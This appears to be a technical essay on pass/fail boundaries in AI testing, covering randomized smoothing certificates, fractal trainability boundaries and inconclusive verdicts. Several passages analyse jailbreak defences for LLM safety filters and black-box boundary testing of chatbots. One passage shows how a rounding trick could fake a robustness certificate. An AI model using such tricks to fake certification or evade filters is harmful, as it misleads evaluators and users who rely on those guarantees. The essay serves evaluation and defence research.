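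A larger σ increases this limit without extra runs, but it makes the inputs noisier and the labels less accurate. To reduce the loss of accuracy, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49 per cent. With σ = 1, it was right on 44 per cent, and right with a certified radius of at least 3 on 12 per cent. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each out of 255.

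### Bounding the distance from both sides

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary, and a bracket gives an upper bound. If 100,000 runs around 35 km/h give a radius of 4.9 km/h, the smoothed classifier has no boundary between 30.1 and 39.9 km/h. For the upper bound, the tester needs a speed at which the smoothed classifier returns a fail. Bisection with repeated noisy runs might lead to 40.2 km/h, where the share of passes is 46 per cent. Of 10,000 fresh runs around that speed, about 4,600 would typically pass, which is enough to show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the share is below one half.

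The pass at 35 and the fail at 40.2 form a confidence bracket for the smoothed classifier, so with at least 99.8 per cent confidence, the nearest boundary point is between 4.9 and 5.2 km/h from 35. The tester can also calculate a radius at the failing end. That radius is 0.12 km/h, so the smoothed classifier fails everywhere between 40.08 and 40.32, and the upper bound drops to about 5.1 km/h.

Both bounds have to come from noisy runs, because a single run at exactly 40.2 km/h shows what the original assistant does there, and the smoothed label may differ.

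### A failing zone that smoothing erases

Suppose the assistant also fails between 30.2 and 30.4 km/h. With σ = 2, only 4 per cent of the noisy runs around 30.3 km/h fall in this range, so the smoothed classifier passes at 30.3 with p = 0.96, ignoring sampling error, and the radius is 3.5 km/h. The tester correctly certifies that the smoothed classifier passes from 26.8 to 33.8 km/h, although the car hits the obstacle at every speed from 30.2 to 30.4.

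Smoothing erases any isolated failing zone narrower than about 1.35σ, or 2.7 km/h in the example. With σ = 0.1 km/h, the example's failing zone remains, because 68 per cent of the runs around 30.3 km/h fail. But even 100,000 runs with the same result certify a distance of at most 0.38 km/h in each direction. Covering the range from 0 to 40 km/h would take more than 50 certificates and five million runs, and a failing zone 0.1 km/h wide could still go unnoticed.

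This problem disappears if the software uses the smoothed classifier itself. It could classify many copies of each camera image, each with random noise added, and act on the majority label. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per prediction on ImageNet, which took 0.15 seconds, and let the classifier abstain when the vote was close, which happened on 12 per cent of images. This works for a component that classifies images, but not for the braking test as a whole, because a car approaching an obstacle at 30.3 km/h can't take a majority vote over what would have happened at other speeds.

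### Discarded runs

Near the top of the speed range, some of the random speeds exceed 64 km/h, and the tester may want to discard them and take the majority of the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the radius formula is still valid after this step. This holds because the permitted speeds form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If drivers could use the assistant only below 30 and above 50 km/h, the set would not be convex and the formula could give too large a radius.

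In their counterexample, a model has one numerical input and σ is 1. The tester keeps only noisy inputs on which the model is more than 90 per cent confident, those below −1 (label 0) and above 1 (label 1). For an input of −0.1, the tester discards 68 per cent of the noisy inputs, and 57.6 per cent of the rest have label 0. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the radii calculated for a published image classifier that filters by confidence.

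The remedy is to include the discarded runs in the total. The two labels then have shares of 18.4 and 13.6 per cent, and the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = 0.1,

which is correct. This needs no extra runs and leaves the smoothed labels unchanged.

### Rounding errors

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. When a computer adds noise to a number, it rounds the result, and the rounding can leave traces of the original number. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and passes the input if the result is exactly the same. Nearly every noisy copy of 210/255 passes. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard calculation certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. But 0 lies within that radius, 0.82 away, and its smoothed label is fail because only 46 per cent of its noisy copies pass.

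They extended the trick to the small colour images of CIFAR-10, which they divided into two classes. Their classifier had a certified radius of 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, yet each had another image within distance 1 that got a different label. A company that knew the test images in advance could use such a classifier to fake a robustness test.

Voráček and Hein also give a corrected procedure that is valid in floating-point arithmetic. For images, whose pixels have whole-number brightness levels, it takes almost no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the original procedure, so the error seems to matter mainly when someone exploits it.

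### Inputs with many dimensions

The radius measures Euclidean distance, so in a large image it allows only a very small change to every pixel at once. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of d = 150,528 numbers. Changing each number by c gives a Euclidean distance of c√d, so a radius of 0.5 allows c to be at most 0.0013, or about a third of one brightness level.

This is partly a limit of the method. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues cite several proofs for the case where distance is the largest change to any one number. These proofs show that if the classifier is to remain accurate, a certificate based only on p has a radius of at most order 1/√d. Cohen and colleagues had partly answered this concern by noting that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so σ can grow with the resolution.

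Mohapatra and colleagues reply that the noisy runs can be used to estimate the direction in which the share of passes falls fastest, and how steeply, as well as p itself. If the share falls as steeply as is possible for that value of p, the original classifier must be the worst case, with a single flat boundary, and the certified region is everything on one side of it. If the slope is less steep, the classifier isn't the worst case, and the region also grows. In their experiments, using the slope enlarged the regions considerably for some measures of distance, but only slightly for ordinary Euclidean distance.

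They also prove that, however discontinuous the original classifier is, the smoothed pass share is infinitely differentiable and all its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. A tester who knew all those derivatives could in principle calculate the exact boundary, but in practice has to estimate each one from noisy runs.

### Hiding words instead of adding noise

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, but a tester can hide words at random. Suppose each word is hidden with probability β, and an attacker replaces d words. With probability βᵈ, all the replaced words are hidden, and the model sees exactly what it would have seen before the attack. The majority share can therefore fall by at most 1 − βᵈ, and the smoothed label is certain to stay the same if

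p − (1 − βᵈ) > ½.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound and the Gaussian one from the same worst-case argument. Lee and colleagues (2019) had already applied that argument to discrete inputs, using noise that replaces values at random instead of hiding them.

With β = 0.5, the bound doesn't allow even one changed word, whatever p is. With β = 0.9 and p = 0.95, it allows five. But hiding 90 per cent of "Take me home slowly, the road is wet" leaves less than one word on average, which is too little for any model to work out the instruction.

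A safety filter can use a lower target rate, for instance by blocking a request if more than 10 per cent of its noisy copies look harmful. With β = 0.9 and p = 1, the bound then allows 21 changed words, but the lower rate also makes the filter block more harmless requests.

### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues certified filters that use a language model to detect harmful requests. The average radius was 2.02 tokens for a filter based on GPT-4o. It was 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B, but only for attacks that replace tokens in a designated area at the end of the prompt. These radii are too small to cover many paraphrases.

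The upper bound on the distance is also uncertain. When Chen and colleagues attacked randomly smoothed filters by adding 20 tokens, the filters withstood more than 60 per cent of the attacks. They doubt that the filters are that robust, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and suggest that the randomness prevented the search from finding existing attacks. The true radius could therefore be anywhere between the certified two to six tokens and the unknown length of the shortest successful attack.

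*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, an average of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Its method shows the model a random 70 per cent of the tokens in a request. Let ρ be the probability that this selection avoids every changed token. The theorem, as printed, requires the shares of the two labels to differ by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ). For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a difference of more than 1.4. The difference can't exceed 1, so the proof doesn't certify even one changed token. With the 100,000 samples used, even the printed condition can certify at most seven changed tokens. The paper also reports that the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. That result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it covers only the attacks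 tested.

Some guarantees depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that real attacks instead become gradually less successful as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one. This is more realistic, but an attack that tolerates more altered characters than the tested ones could still get through.

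When a request contains both text and an image, separate certificates for each don't cover an attack that changes both. Suppose 90 per cent of the noisy copies look harmful to a filter with τ = ½. If only the image changes, the filter tolerates a distance of 1.28σ. If the attacker also replaces two words and β is 0.9, the share may drop to 71 per cent, for which the Gaussian bound guarantees only 0.55σ. This two-step calculation is valid but may understate the distance the filter tolerates. Delattre and colleagues derive the exact worst case for both changes together and calculate it by solving an equation in one unknown.

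Running time is a further obstacle, since 100,000 runs for a single input take 28 hours if the model takes one second per answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore studies how the certified radius shrinks with fewer runs, for attacks that change only the image. If all runs agree, 100 runs certify a radius of 1.5σ at 99.9 per cent confidence, about 40 per cent of the 3.8σ certified by 100,000 runs.

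*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input to certify a language model that detects network intrusions. The model withstood attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than the certificates guaranteed, which the paper attributes to the small number of samples. But the paper measured resistance to attacks only on inputs the model had classified correctly, while the certified figure also includes the model's mistakes. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

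## Discontinuous and fractal boundaries

If one input passes and another fails, there is a boundary point between them, however irregular the classifier is. But the more irregular the classifier is, the less we can infer from such a pair about nearby inputs.

Whether the score jumps does not determine how irregular the boundary is. The assistant that switches braking routines above 41.3 km/h has a jump in spare distance at that speed, but its boundary is a single point, the simplest possible. Even a continuous score can cross its threshold infinitely often within 1 km/h.

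### Where jumps enter AI systems

In an ordinary neural network, every step from the input to the class scores is continuous. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that a jump occurs only when the network turns those scores into a label. Systems built on language models have more places where a jump can occur.

Tokenization is the earliest source of discontinuity. Suppose a language model receives the car's speed as text. The speeds 39.9 and 40.0 are only 0.1 km/h apart, but they differ in every digit, and the model converts each token into its own list of numbers. The calculation is continuous from those lists onwards, but the score can still jump between 39.9 and 40.0 because the two inputs are already far apart when they enter the network.

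The model's probabilities for the next token are continuous in these lists of numbers, but the choice of the most likely token is not. This matters little for a one-word verdict, because the two possible words are about equally likely at the boundary. In a longer answer, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a tiny change in the numbers can change one word and everything after it. A score calculated from the finished answer can then jump by a large amount.

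Some models also contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest routing scores. The routing scores and each expert's output are continuous. But if the model uses two experts per token, its output jumps where the second- and third-ranked experts swap ranks, unless those two give the same output there.

Whether low-precision arithmetic breaks continuity depends on which numbers are rounded. Rounding only the stored weights produces a slightly different network that is still continuous in its input. Rounding the intermediate results makes the score a step function, usually with small steps. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reduced the precision of Llama-2-7B from 8 bits to 4 and found that labels flipped mainly where the model had been most uncertain.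 This shows that precision can move a boundary, so the verdict protocol should specify the precision, but it doesn't show that the score jumps.

Tool calls add another kind of jump. Suppose the assistant consults a weather service when it estimates the chance of rain at more than one half, and brakes earlier if the reply is "wet". Even if the estimate is continuous, the decision to call the service and the "wet" or "dry" reply are not, so the spare distance can jump wherever either one changes.

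### The uncertainty exponent

If a tester knows the car's speed only to within ε, the label is in doubt at every speed within ε of the boundary. One way to measure a boundary's irregularity is to see how quickly the share of such inputs shrinks as ε does. Grebogi and colleagues introduced this measure in 1983 for physical systems that can end up in one of several final states, as *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) recounts. For small ε, the share is proportional to

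ε^α, where α = D − d.

Here D is the dimension of the space and d is the dimension of the boundary, meaning that about (1/ε)^d boxes of side ε cover the boundary. Each box has volume ε^D, so together they fill about ε^(D−d) of the space. A smooth curve in a plane has d = 1, so its uncertainty exponent α is 2 − 1 = 1. A fractal curve in a plane has detail at every scale and a dimension between 1 and 2, so its α is below 1.

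Boundaries on a line can be fractal too. Suppose the assistant passes up to 30 km/h and fails from 57 km/h upward. Between these speeds, it passes in the middle third, from 39 to 48 km/h. It fails in the middle third of each of the two remaining stretches, passes in the middle third of each of the four stretches that then remain, and so on without end. The boundary consists of the points that no middle third covers, called the Cantor set. Dividing ε by three reduces the share near this boundary to two thirds of its previous value, compared with one third for a single limit. The exponent is therefore 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.37.

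*Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) gives an even lower value for a mathematical model of connected nerve cells. The model has four variables, and the boundary between the starting points that lead to its two final states has dimension 3.82.

| Boundary | α | Reduction in ε that halves the share | Reduction in ε that cuts it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
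| Smooth | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Cantor set on a line | 0.37 | 6.5 times | about 510 times |
| Dimension 1.8 in a plane | 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| Coupled neurons | 0.18 | about 50 times | about 400,000 times |

### What a fractal boundary does to tracing

Bisection takes no more queries on a fractal boundary than on a smooth one, because it finds only one boundary point. Tracing takes many more. In a square with sides of length L, coming within ε of the whole boundary takes roughly (L/ε)^d queries, where d is the boundary's dimension. If L/ε is 1,000, that is about 1,000 queries for a smooth curve and 250,000 for a boundary of dimension 1.8. A full grid takes a million queries, only about four times as many as tracing the fractal boundary.

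Each time the tester halves ε, the traced boundary of dimension 1.8 also becomes about 1.7 times as long. Every bracket from the earlier, coarser walk remains valid, but the shape that walk drew does not approximate a final curve.

### Labels mixed at every scale

In the example of rational and irrational speeds, every speed was a boundary point, but the passing speeds had zero total length. Passing and failing speeds can also both have positive total length in every interval, however short. Suppose we write each speed as a binary fraction of 64 km/h and divide its digits into blocks of one, two, three and so on, and the assistant passes if an even number of blocks contain only zeros. The number of such blocks averages ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it is finite for almost every speed.

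The first three blocks determine which 1 km/h stretch the speed lies in, and later blocks can still change the label. In every 1 km/h stretch, one label covers 88.5 per cent of the length and the other 11.5 per cent. In stretches a sixteenth as wide, the split is 94 to 6. Every speed is a boundary point and α is 0, so a smaller ε doesn't reduce the share in doubt. *Basin entropy* (2016) also gives an α of 0 for riddled basins, a counterpart in physics where starting points with different outcomes lie arbitrarily close together.

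Yet two speeds drawn at random from the same interval of 1/16 km/h have the same label 89 per cent of the time. The exponent doesn't reflect this, and *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) also notes that the exponent misses relevant features of a boundary. A tester may care more about how often nearby inputs have the same label than about whether a boundary point is nearby.

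### Fractal boundaries between successful and failed training

The clearest evidence of fractal boundaries in machine learning comes from training, where each input is a choice of training settings and the label is pass if training succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a small network with 16 hidden units. He varied two learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and kept everything else fixed, including the starting weights. Each image covers 4,096 by 4,096 combinations, or nearly 17 million training runs. He zoomed in by a factor of two about 50 times, until rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic became visible.

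Sohl-Dickstein found new detail at scales spanning more than ten powers of ten in all six kinds of experiment he tried. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) reports that the estimated dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. Halving the share in doubt requires making ε 2.3 times smaller at dimension 1.17 and about 10¹⁵ times smaller at 1.98. However, Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand, and he notes that other parts of the boundary are not fractal, such as where the first layer's learning rate is so small that training reduces to linear regression.

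*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024) shows that this effect can occur without a network, using a single parameter x. Gradient descent repeatedly moves x downhill by the slope times the learning rate. On the curve x², it converges for learning rates below 1 and diverges above, so the boundary is one point. Liu added a ripple, 0.2 cos(20πx), to the curve. A small change in the learning rate can then move x to a different part of a ripple, where the slope is different, and later steps magnify the difference.

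Liu divided the learning rates from 0 to 1.5 into up to 2³² intervals and counted those whose two ends had different labels. The count grew almost in proportion to the number of intervals, which gives a dimension of 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The uncertainty exponent is therefore 0.004, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the ripple multiplied x² instead, the dimension was 0.837, and halving the share of learning rates in doubt would require an ε about 70 times smaller. When the ripple was added rather than multiplied, the fractal appeared only if the ripple was strong enough to make the curve bend downwards in places.

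Torkamandi repeated the experiment on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It had 95,973 parameters and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. He varied one learning rate for the attention layers and another for the rest. In one region, the dimension stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 as he zoomed in from steps of 10⁻⁵ to steps of 10⁻¹¹. In two other regions, it was about 1.82 and 1.56, so a single exponent doesn't describe the whole boundary.

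Values close to 2 need a further check, because labels assigned by coin toss would also produce them. Torkamandi fixed the starting weights and the data, which removes the main source of chance, but the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can still vary. Training several times with exactly the same learning rates would show whether the labels are stable.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) contains a proof that doesn't depend on resolution, for a simple model in which training adjusts weights to make their product match a target. The inputs are the starting weights. With a penalty on large weights, the region where training converges has a fractal boundary. Without the penalty, the region differs from one with a smooth boundary only by a set of zero volume.

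### Whether irregularity at finite resolution is fractal

Strictly speaking, the boundary in Liu's computer experiment is not fractal, because a fractal boundary requires training that never ends. Each training step applies a smooth formula, so the total loss after 1,000 steps is an analytic function of the learning rate (one that a power series describes near every point). Such a function can cross the threshold for divergence only finitely many times between 0 and 1.5, so the number of boundary intervals would stop growing once the grid was fine enough.

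This makes no difference to a tester who can't use a finer grid than Liu's. It is more useful to measure how the share in doubt changes over the distances that matter in practice. The tester can do this by drawing random inputs, moving each one by ε, recording how often the label changes, and then repeating the test with ε/2. Suppose the label changes in 20 per cent of pairs at ε. At ε/2, it should change in about 10 per cent if α is 1, and in about 17 per cent if α is 0.2. With 10,000 pairs at each distance, the estimate of α is accurate to within about 0.1. The tester should also run some inputs twice without moving them, because labels that vary from run to run make α look close to 0.

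Because very small scales are hard to reach, physicists have looked for tests that work at one resolution. *A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy* (2022) describes one based on how mixed the labels are in small boxes along the boundary. An earlier version required the entropy, which measures this mixing, to be above ln 2. With only two labels, entropy can't exceed ln 2, so that version could not have detected a fractal pass/fail boundary. The newer test also works for two labels. However, no test at one resolution can rule out that the boundary becomes smooth at a finer one.

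A slowly shrinking share of inputs near the boundary doesn't require a fractal either. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study the probability that both labels occur within a distance r of a random input. In their hardest cases, the correct label alternates across many small stretches. A classifier that follows every change in label puts many inputs close to a boundary, while one that ignores the changes gets some inputs wrong. As r shrinks, the combined loss can fall as slowly as a fractional power of r, even though each case has only finitely many stretches.

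### Measured boundaries of trained models

The training experiments don't show that a trained model has a fractal boundary between the inputs it passes and those it fails. For language models, the closest measurements come from Zhao and colleagues, who compared six models, including GPT-4o. They gave each model 128 points in a plane, written as text and labelled as belonging to one of two groups, and asked it to label every point on a 50 by 50 grid. The models divided the plane into irregular fragments, even though a straight line could separate the two groups.

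Adding examples improved accuracy but did not make the boundaries smoother, and larger models did not have smoother boundaries than small ones. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved Llama-3-8B's boundary. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model on 1,000 similar tasks. The boundaries were smoother with new input layers that received the numbers directly instead of as text than with a new output layer. This is consistent with tokenization causing part of the irregularity, but the training may have had other effects too.

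A 50 by 50 grid is too coarse to show whether the fragments continue at smaller scales. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) objects that studies of this kind cover only specially designed toy tasks, not ordinary text generation.

The boundaries of image classifiers look more regular. For a smooth boundary, the volume of the ε-neighbourhood is approximately 2ε times the boundary's surface area when ε is small. Burfitt and colleagues estimated this volume for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They drew 100,000 random points in a region, such as the area around the training images, and at each point used an adversarial attack to look for a different label within ε. The share of successful attacks estimates the volume. The sampling error of this estimate is almost certainly below one percentage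 point, however many pixels the images have.

The values of ε were between 0.0003 and 0.003, where 1 is the difference between a black and a white pixel. At these distances, the volume grew roughly in proportion to ε, as it should if α is 1. For networks with several convolutional layers, the volume around the training images was lowest at or just before the settings with the best test accuracy.

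This result is weaker evidence of smoothness than it may seem. The networks consist of finitely many linear pieces, so α must equal 1 once ε is small enough, and the experiment shows only that the distances tested were roughly small enough. The attack also follows the slope of the network's score, so it can miss a small island that doesn't affect the slope at the starting point. Burfitt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is in principle a lower bound.

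*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also found regularity in image networks. The distance from test images to the boundary increased smoothly from one direction to the next, with the directions ordered from the nearest boundary point outwards.

### Counting only boundary points with volume on both sides

Some irregularities have zero volume, such as a single failing speed in a range of passing speeds. Mathematicians can remove them by defining the boundary in terms of volume. A point then belongs to the boundary if neither label's share of a ball around it tends to zero as the ball shrinks. *Lipschitz numbers and fine differentiability on metric measure spaces* (2026) explains that the ordinary boundary is too sensitive to small oscillations. *Fractional perimeter from a fractal perspective* (2016) notes that one can make a set's ordinary boundary as large as one likes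 without changing the set's perimeter.

A single limit at 41.3 km/h still counts as a boundary point, because pass and fail each fill half of every small stretch centered on it. An isolated failing speed does not count, because it has no length. A failing zone from 30.2 to 30.4 km/h does have length, so it keeps both its boundary points. The assistant that passes only at rational speeds has no boundary. In the training model without a penalty, the zero-volume exceptions disappear and only the smooth boundary remains.

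The price is that a pass at 40 and a fail at 44 no longer prove anything on their own, because either could be an isolated exception. The proof now requires both labels to have positive volume. Szenes, in *Exceptional points for Lebesgue's density theorem on the real line*, gives a short argument for inputs on a line. If both labels have positive length, there is a speed a around which passes fill nearly all of every small enough stretch, and a speed b around which fails do. Suppose a is the lower of the two, and let

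F(x) = (total length of passing speeds between x and b) + x/2.

Just above a, F falls, because the first term decreases by almost 1 km/h for each km/h of speed, while the second increases by only half as much. Just below b, F rises. F therefore has its lowest value at some speed p between a and b. Since F is no lower at p − r than at p, passes fill at least half of the stretch from p − r to p. Similarly, F is no lower at p + r than at p, so fails fill at least half of the stretch from p to p + r. Each label fills at least a quarter of every small stretch centered on p, so p is a boundary point in the new sense.

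This was a problem in a 1983 Hungarian student competition. Kurka (2011) proved in *Optimal quality of exceptional points for the Lebesgue density theorem* that the largest share that works for every classifier is about 0.268, slightly more than a quarter.

With several variables, the existence of boundary points follows from a theorem by Herbert Federer. He proved that a set has finite perimeter exactly when its volume-based boundary has finite surface area, and *A new Federer-type characterization of sets of finite perimeter in metric spaces* (2019) extends this result. If that boundary were empty, the set would have zero perimeter and would fill either all of the space or none of it, apart from exceptions with no volume.

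The tester can meet the new condition by drawing inputs at random. If the failing speeds near 44 km/h had zero total length, a randomly drawn speed there would fail with probability zero. So if a random speed from a short interval around 40 passes and one from a short interval around 44 fails, a volume-based boundary point almost certainly lies between the outer ends of the two intervals. Bisection also works if the tester draws each query from a short interval around the midpoint.

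The new definition doesn't help when both labels have positive length in every interval. In the example with binary digits, every interval of speeds still contains a volume-based boundary point.

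## Verdicts that are disputed, vague or missing

Suppose the assistant stops the car with its bumper touching the obstacle. If the test's rubric doesn't cover this case, the run has no verdict. If one judge fails every contact and another fails only contact that does damage, the verdict is disputed, although each judge follows a clear rule. A criterion can also be vague. If the rubric requires the car to brake "comfortably", someone who knows the exact braking force may still be unable to say where comfort ends. Repeating the run doesn't help in any of these cases, because the car would do the same thing again.

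### A third label and two boundaries

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, use a third verdict, inconclusive, for tests that can't be judged pass or fail. Their tool, AgentEval, tests customer-service chatbots, such as one that cancels flights. It finds points in a conversation where the chatbot has to check something before going on, and tries to get past them, for instance by answering "yes" before the chatbot has asked for confirmation. (The paper calls these points workflow boundaries, which are different from boundaries between passing and failing inputs.) A language model then judges the transcript. The verdict is pass if the transcript meets the success criteria and avoids the failure criteria, fail if it doesn't, and inconclusive if there isn't enough evidence to decide, perhaps because the conversation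 ended before the check.

The enclosure theorem applies to any set of inputs, so a tester can apply it to the passes and to the fails separately. A path from a pass to a fail leaves the set of passes and enters the set of fails, so it contains a boundary point of each set.

Suppose the car stops with a visible gap at speeds up to 40.3 km/h. Above 40.3 and up to 40.6 km/h, it stops touching the obstacle but leaves no mark, and the test returns "inconclusive". At higher speeds it dents the obstacle and fails. The first six bisection queries narrow the range to a pass at 40 km/h and a fail at 41 km/h, and the seventh is inconclusive. The search then splits in two, one for the boundary between pass and inconclusive and one for the boundary between inconclusive and fail.

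| Query (km/h) | Verdict | Edge of the passes (km/h) | Edge of the fails (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 | inconclusive | 40 to 40.5 | 40.5 to 41 |
| 40.25 | pass | 40.25 to 40.5 | 40.5 to 41 |
| 40.375 | inconclusive | 40.25 to 40.375 | 40.5 to 41 |
| 40.75 | fail | 40.25 to 40.375 | 40.5 to 40.75 |
| 40.625 | fail | 40.25 to 40.375 | 40.5 to 40.625 |

The whole search takes 11 queries, compared with 9 for a single boundary at the same precision. In the worst case, adding a third label nearly doubles the number of queries.

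Every bracket from a passing speed to a faster failing speed contains a place where passes give way to fails, with only inconclusive speeds, if any, in between. Let f be the point where the failing speeds in the bracket begin, and let p be the highest point up to f that has passes at it or arbitrarily close below it. Every speed strictly between p and f is then inconclusive. If p equals f, the two boundaries meet and there is no inconclusive band. As with two labels, there may be further bands that the search never comes near.

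A tester who wants only two labels can count inconclusive runs as fails, which puts the boundary at 40.3 km/h, or as passes, which puts it at 40.6 km/h. Either choice is valid as long as the tester reports it. Discarding the inconclusive runs is worse, because it leaves a gap in the range of speeds between the passes and the fails, so no remaining speed has both arbitrarily close to it.

More data can resolve some inconclusive verdicts. AgentAssay's come from too few runs, so more runs would settle them, and a longer conversation might settle one of AgentEval's. But the verdict on the car touching the obstacle will stay inconclusive until someone changes the rubric.

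### A bracket belongs to its verdict protocol

Suppose two judges label the runs. The strict judge fails any contact, and the lenient judge fails only contact that leaves a dent. If the strict judge fails a run at 40.4 km/h and the lenient judge passes one at 40.5, the tester seems to have an excellent bracket, only 0.1 km/h wide, and may conclude that driving faster helps. Labels from both judges on both runs would show whether the verdict changed because of the speed or the judge.

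| Speed (km/h) | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40.4 | fail | pass |
| 40.5 | fail | pass |

Neither judge distinguishes between the two speeds. The judges would disagree in the same way about a single run, which would give a "bracket" of width zero.

The enclosure theorem still holds here if an input consists of a speed and a judge. On any chain from (40.4, strict) to (40.5, lenient), the label changes at a step that replaces the judge but keeps the same speed. A bracket is therefore evidence about speed only if the rest of the verdict protocol is the same at both ends. The tester can check this by having each judge label both ends, which requires no new runs, and so no new collisions, if the original runs were recorded.

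A dispute matters less when the disputed quantity changes steeply. If a car just stops in time from 40.3 km/h, then with the same braking from the same point it would hit the obstacle at about 5 km/h when starting at 40.6 km/h, and at about 7.5 km/h when starting at 41 km/h. So although the strict and lenient judges differ a great deal in principle, they disagree only about starting speeds within a range of 0.3 km/h.

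With a panel of judges, the tester can record a pass or a fail when the judges are unanimous and use the third label when they are split. A path from a unanimous pass to a unanimous fail contains a boundary point for each judge, because each judge passes one end and fails the other. These points may differ, so the judges can agree that a boundary exists without agreeing on where it is.

The protocol also includes the information available to the judge. AgentEval's judge reads only the conversation, so a chatbot that cancelled a booking without mentioning it could pass. A judge with access to the booking database would fail it. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation and count only faults visible in the text.

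If a formula replaces the judge, someone still has to choose the cut-off. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, search for the boundary between questions a model can answer confidently and questions it can't. They count a question as within the model's knowledge when the entropy of the model's response, a measure of its uncertainty, is below a threshold. Their experiments use thresholds of 40 and 170. The same response, with an entropy of 100, would place a question beyond the boundary under the first threshold and within it under the second.

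### How consistent automated judges are

The labelling model in Larsen's study gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 sets of five identical answers, which is one measure of a judge's consistency with itself. If its errors were spread evenly over all the answers, about one label in 80 would be unusual. The errors more likely cluster on a few borderline answers, which are the ones a boundary search leads to.

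Lin and colleagues compared AgentEval's reports with those of an auditor who could see the chatbots' source code. The false-alarm rates for boundary tests, averaged over five repetitions for each of four chatbots, were 3 to 7 per cent. Those rates are low enough for a list of suspected faults that someone will check, but not for an unchecked bracket. If a judge wrongly failed 5 per cent of good runs, 20 tests of a flawless chatbot would produce at least one fail 64 per cent of the time, and the tester could then pair that fail with a pass to form a false bracket.

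Agreement with people varies more. Wang and Lu tested their entropy rule on three sets of questions that people had sorted into answerable and unanswerable. The rule correctly classified 61 to 80 per cent of the answerable questions and 57 to 78 per cent of the unanswerable ones. With the two kinds weighted equally, its accuracy was 67 to 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, but it did better than the seven other confidence measures they tried.

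METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested their judgement in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Automated verdicts are therefore likely to be less dependable where quality is a matter of judgement than where a program can check the answer.

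### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR's best-known measure of AI capability, the 50 per cent time horizon, depends heavily on the verdict protocol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, defining it as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

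To estimate it, METR times people on each task and runs the model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. One can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

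where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is the steepness. At t = h the probability is one half.

The horizon is thus the task length that marks the boundary for a target success rate of one half, but METR finds it by fitting a curve rather than by enclosing it between two lengths. The formula also assumes that success always becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which is a form of monotonicity.

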